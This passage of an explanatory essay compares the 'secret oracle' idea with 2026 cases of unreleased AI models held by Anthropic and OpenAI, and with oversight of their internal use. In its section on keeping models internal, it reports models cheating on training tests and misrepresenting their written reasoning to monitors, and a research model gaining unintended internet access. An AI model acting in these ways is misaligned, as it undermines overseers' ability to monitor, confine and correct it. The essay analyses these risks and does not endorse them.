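| How it works | The company can keep its code and methods, but distillation lets others copy some of the resulting abilities. |
| What the operators ask | The company can keep its own questions private, and it can see many of its customers' questions. |
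| What it answers | The company can keep a particular answer, but a customer who thinks of the same question may get a similar one. |

Once a company sells the machine's answers to the public, it can no longer surprise a world that doesn't know such a machine exists, and any single answer is much less likely to stay exclusive. But public sale reveals little about how the company's own staff use the machine. Nobody outside can tell whether they are asking it to fix a program or to plan a move against a competitor.

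## What unreleased models restore of the plan

The leading AI companies also have stronger models that nobody can buy. Only a company's staff and chosen partners can question such a model, and everyone else learns its answers only if the company publishes them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each used unreleased models to get answers that nobody else was known to have.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

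Before letting most of its staff use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. This was its first such review. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, staff began to use an early version on 24 February. They found that it could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help.

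Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not sell it to the public. By then its staff had been using the model for six weeks, and some partners for several weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. Someone following the secret oracle plan would hardly have given them access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations were joining.

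Anthropic's staff also searched for flaws themselves and found thousands. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it. For many flaws that nobody had repaired, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. The owners of a secret oracle could use the same method to prove later that they had known an answer. Until they reveal the answer, though, the hash shows only that they have some text, which might be wrong.

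On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) points out that the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. When Fable's filters detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters. So for most purposes, the private advantage lasted about 15 weeks from the first internal use.

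The advantage lasted longer for dangerous questions. Vetted partners could ask Mythos 5 about hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company also limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of organisations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

Anthropic's own biology research comes closer to the secret oracle plan. Fable passes most biology questions to the weaker model, but Anthropic's scientists could put theirs to Mythos 5. They reported that it made parts of drug design about ten times as fast and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 target proteins. In a week of largely independent work, it also carried out a genomics study of 138 animal species, which Anthropic said it would publish in the coming months. Anthropic therefore asked questions that its customers couldn't and kept some of the answers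 to itself for a while. But it disclosed the work and planned to give selected outside biologists similar access. Drug candidates also usually need years of trials, so finding one a few months early gives its owner little power.

The size of Anthropic's lead depended on the task. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. On CAISI's private programming test, it scored barely higher than a model OpenAI was already selling.

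Anthropic chose to restrict the model, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, didn't require it to. Another company with a similar model and policy might therefore have sold its model.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI announced that it had many results before giving details. On 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, but kept the model private.

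Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, about one for every eleven problems. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, which is very close to how people would use an oracle. Many of the proofs came with a Lean version, so a program could do some of the checking.

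The model didn't exist before 28 August, so OpenAI can't have withheld any of the answers for more than 39 days. For the last 15 of those days, mathematicians knew that a machine had solved many open problems, but often not which ones. Anyone working on such a problem risked repeating work OpenAI had already finished.

The questions were also cheap to answer. In August, OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for Sol, one of its public models. At about $200 a result, a company can ask thousands of questions and choose later which answers to reveal.

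Some mathematicians objected to this arrangement. After OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, they instead formed AGMAI, an independent, unpaid group whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The group warns of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". It also asks companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

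AGMAI can only advise. OpenAI consulted it about how to publish the manuscripts, but released hundreds of results from a private model a week after AGMAI asked companies to stop using such models for this work. So the advice seems to have affected how OpenAI shared its results more than how it obtained them.

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Anyone with the relevant training can look for other mistakes in the published papers, but a project that keeps its answers secret has to find all the mistakes in them itself.

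### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, two companies' unreleased models gave the same answer to a central question in computer science, about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to make *n* yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to hold. For example, one condition might be that Anna comes to the party, Ben comes, or Carla stays at home. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as *n* grows.

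Better methods exist, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method would need at least about 2^(*δn*) steps in the worst case, where *δ* is some fixed number greater than zero. Refuting it required a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. As an illustration, if the exponent were the square root of *n*, a puzzle with 10,000 choices would take about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,000 if *δ* were 0.1.

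In its October 2026 paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

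Anthropic published its paper before the end of the month, so it kept the answer for at most 15 days. Any lead it had over OpenAI was at most ten days, and OpenAI may have found the answer first. Outsiders don't know how long OpenAI waited.

One argument for keeping an oracle's answers secret depends on nobody else being about to make the same discovery, but here a competitor made it at almost the same time. But companies with similar models will often be interested in the same famous problems, so the coincidence is weaker evidence about obscure questions. A company that asked its model about a flaw in one particular system might keep the answer to itself for much longer.

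The companies also had little reason to keep this answer secret, because it doesn't by itself provide a practical way to break codes. The new result concerns how the number of steps grows as 3-SAT puzzles get larger. A method that solved large puzzles quickly in practice would be extremely valuable, because finding the secret key to a code can often be rewritten as such a puzzle. The publication of this result doesn't show that a company would also publish such a method.

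### The debate over keeping models internal

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that the companies will ever be able to release their best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the companies had models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that these had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some thought technical work could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

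Researchers gave two main reasons for concern. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests that developers use to train them. The most advanced models also sometimes omit or misrepresent their written reasoning, which developers read to monitor them. An oracle that did this would be especially hard to supervise, since its operators have to judge it by what it writes.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

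Most of these accounts are anonymous, so readers can't tell how widespread the doubts are. But Mills also quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

If the companies keep their best models internal, a few people will control machines that nobody else is allowed to query, as in the secret oracle plan. The companies will have done this because they feared what the models would do in public, not necessarily because they wanted an advantage over anyone. One proposal is for outsiders to benefit through narrower products, for example in science and mathematics, but the companies would then decide which kinds of answers the rest of the world could buy.

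However, internal use looks very different from an oracle in a box. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that company staff may use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. These models may also be able to run code, start training runs and change experimental software. The early writers wanted the tightest restrictions on the most powerful machine, but here companies remove many of those restrictions to make the machine more useful to their staff.

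Confinement can also fail when a company intends to maintain it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

### Outside checks on internal use

The early plan gave outsiders no way to see what the operators were doing. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that rules for internal use of the most advanced systems appeared to be absent, and offered a first draft of a framework. In January 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argued that governments still lacked basic information about internal use because most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to others. A company that never releases its model would therefore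 avoid most of those duties.

Both companies later let outsiders in. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

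These assessors make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model, at least from them. They may be less able to detect a strategic use of an ordinary model. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and a question about how to outmanoeuvre a competitor might fall outside it. A report could also come too late, for instance if it appeared after two months and the company planned to act within one. No published term gives the assessors a vote on what staff may ask, which the public would have had under Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal.

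At least one law covers internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and regularly send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency services office. The law mainly concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company that quietly used a model to overtake its rivals would probably not have to report this use in the summaries.

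The US government has also used export controls to restrict who within a company can use its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's June order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5 and applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Some of the people who had worked with the models could therefore no longer use them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

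This power is blunt because it controls who may question a model, but not what the remaining staff ask it. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and said any power to block unsafe releases should come with a transparent and fair process set out in law.

Governments can also make access more exclusive. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI, too, received a request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A government worried about public release may therefore help concentrate the access that makes an oracle's owners powerful.

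### How the cases compare with the plan

The table compares the secret oracle plan with the unreleased models in these three cases. The plan's column describes its strictest form, in which the owners hide everything.

| | Secret oracle plan | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's mathematics model | Models that refuted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers or actions | Answers only | Agent that can find and exploit flaws | Agent, mostly used to answer one prompt at a time | Used to find an algorithm |
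| Rivals | None close behind | Several | Several | At least one with the same answer |
| Size of lead | A year or more | About seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws | Unknown | For Anthropic, ten days at most on this answer |
| Is its existence known? | No | Yes, announced after six weeks of internal use | Yes, announced within four weeks of the start of training | Yes, disclosed with the results if not before |
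| Hidden answers | Nearly all | Details of flaws that nobody had repaired | Most results, for up to 39 days | Anthropic's for up to 15 days, OpenAI's for an unknown time |
| Outside scrutiny | None | Government and private testers | Mathematicians who could advise but not decide | Other researchers, after publication |
| Intent to stop others | Yes, if the owners attempt a pivotal act | None documented | None documented | None documented |

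Unreleased models restore exclusive access to a machine and, for a few weeks or months, to answers no one else can get. They don't restore the long lead, and neither company hid its model's existence for long. Nothing on record shows either company using one of these models to stop a competitor. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it publicly wrote that the United States and its allies must maintain "a decisive lead in AI technology", but it was referring to countries rather than companies. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that the whole industry agree to limits on AI development, which would restrain OpenAI as well as its rivals.

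It is harder to establish whether unreleased models are helping their owners build even better ones. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached the point of compressing two years of AI progress into one. It attributed the model's unusually large gains to other causes, but was less confident of this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. That judgement does not cover the stronger models the company has developed since. If one of them is now doing much of the research, Anthropic's lead could be growing without the company sharing any of the model's answers.

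Other possibilities are speculation. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws it found to attack other people's software. Instead, it reported flaws to the people who could fix them. There is no evidence that it held any back for its own use, but an outsider would struggle to find such evidence because a flaw a company keeps secret looks the same as one nobody has found.

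The published cases are also a biased sample, because the companies chose which answers to reveal. OpenAI disclosed that it asked its model about 4,000 mathematics problems, but the public has no comparable figure for questions about chips, competitors or how to build the next model.
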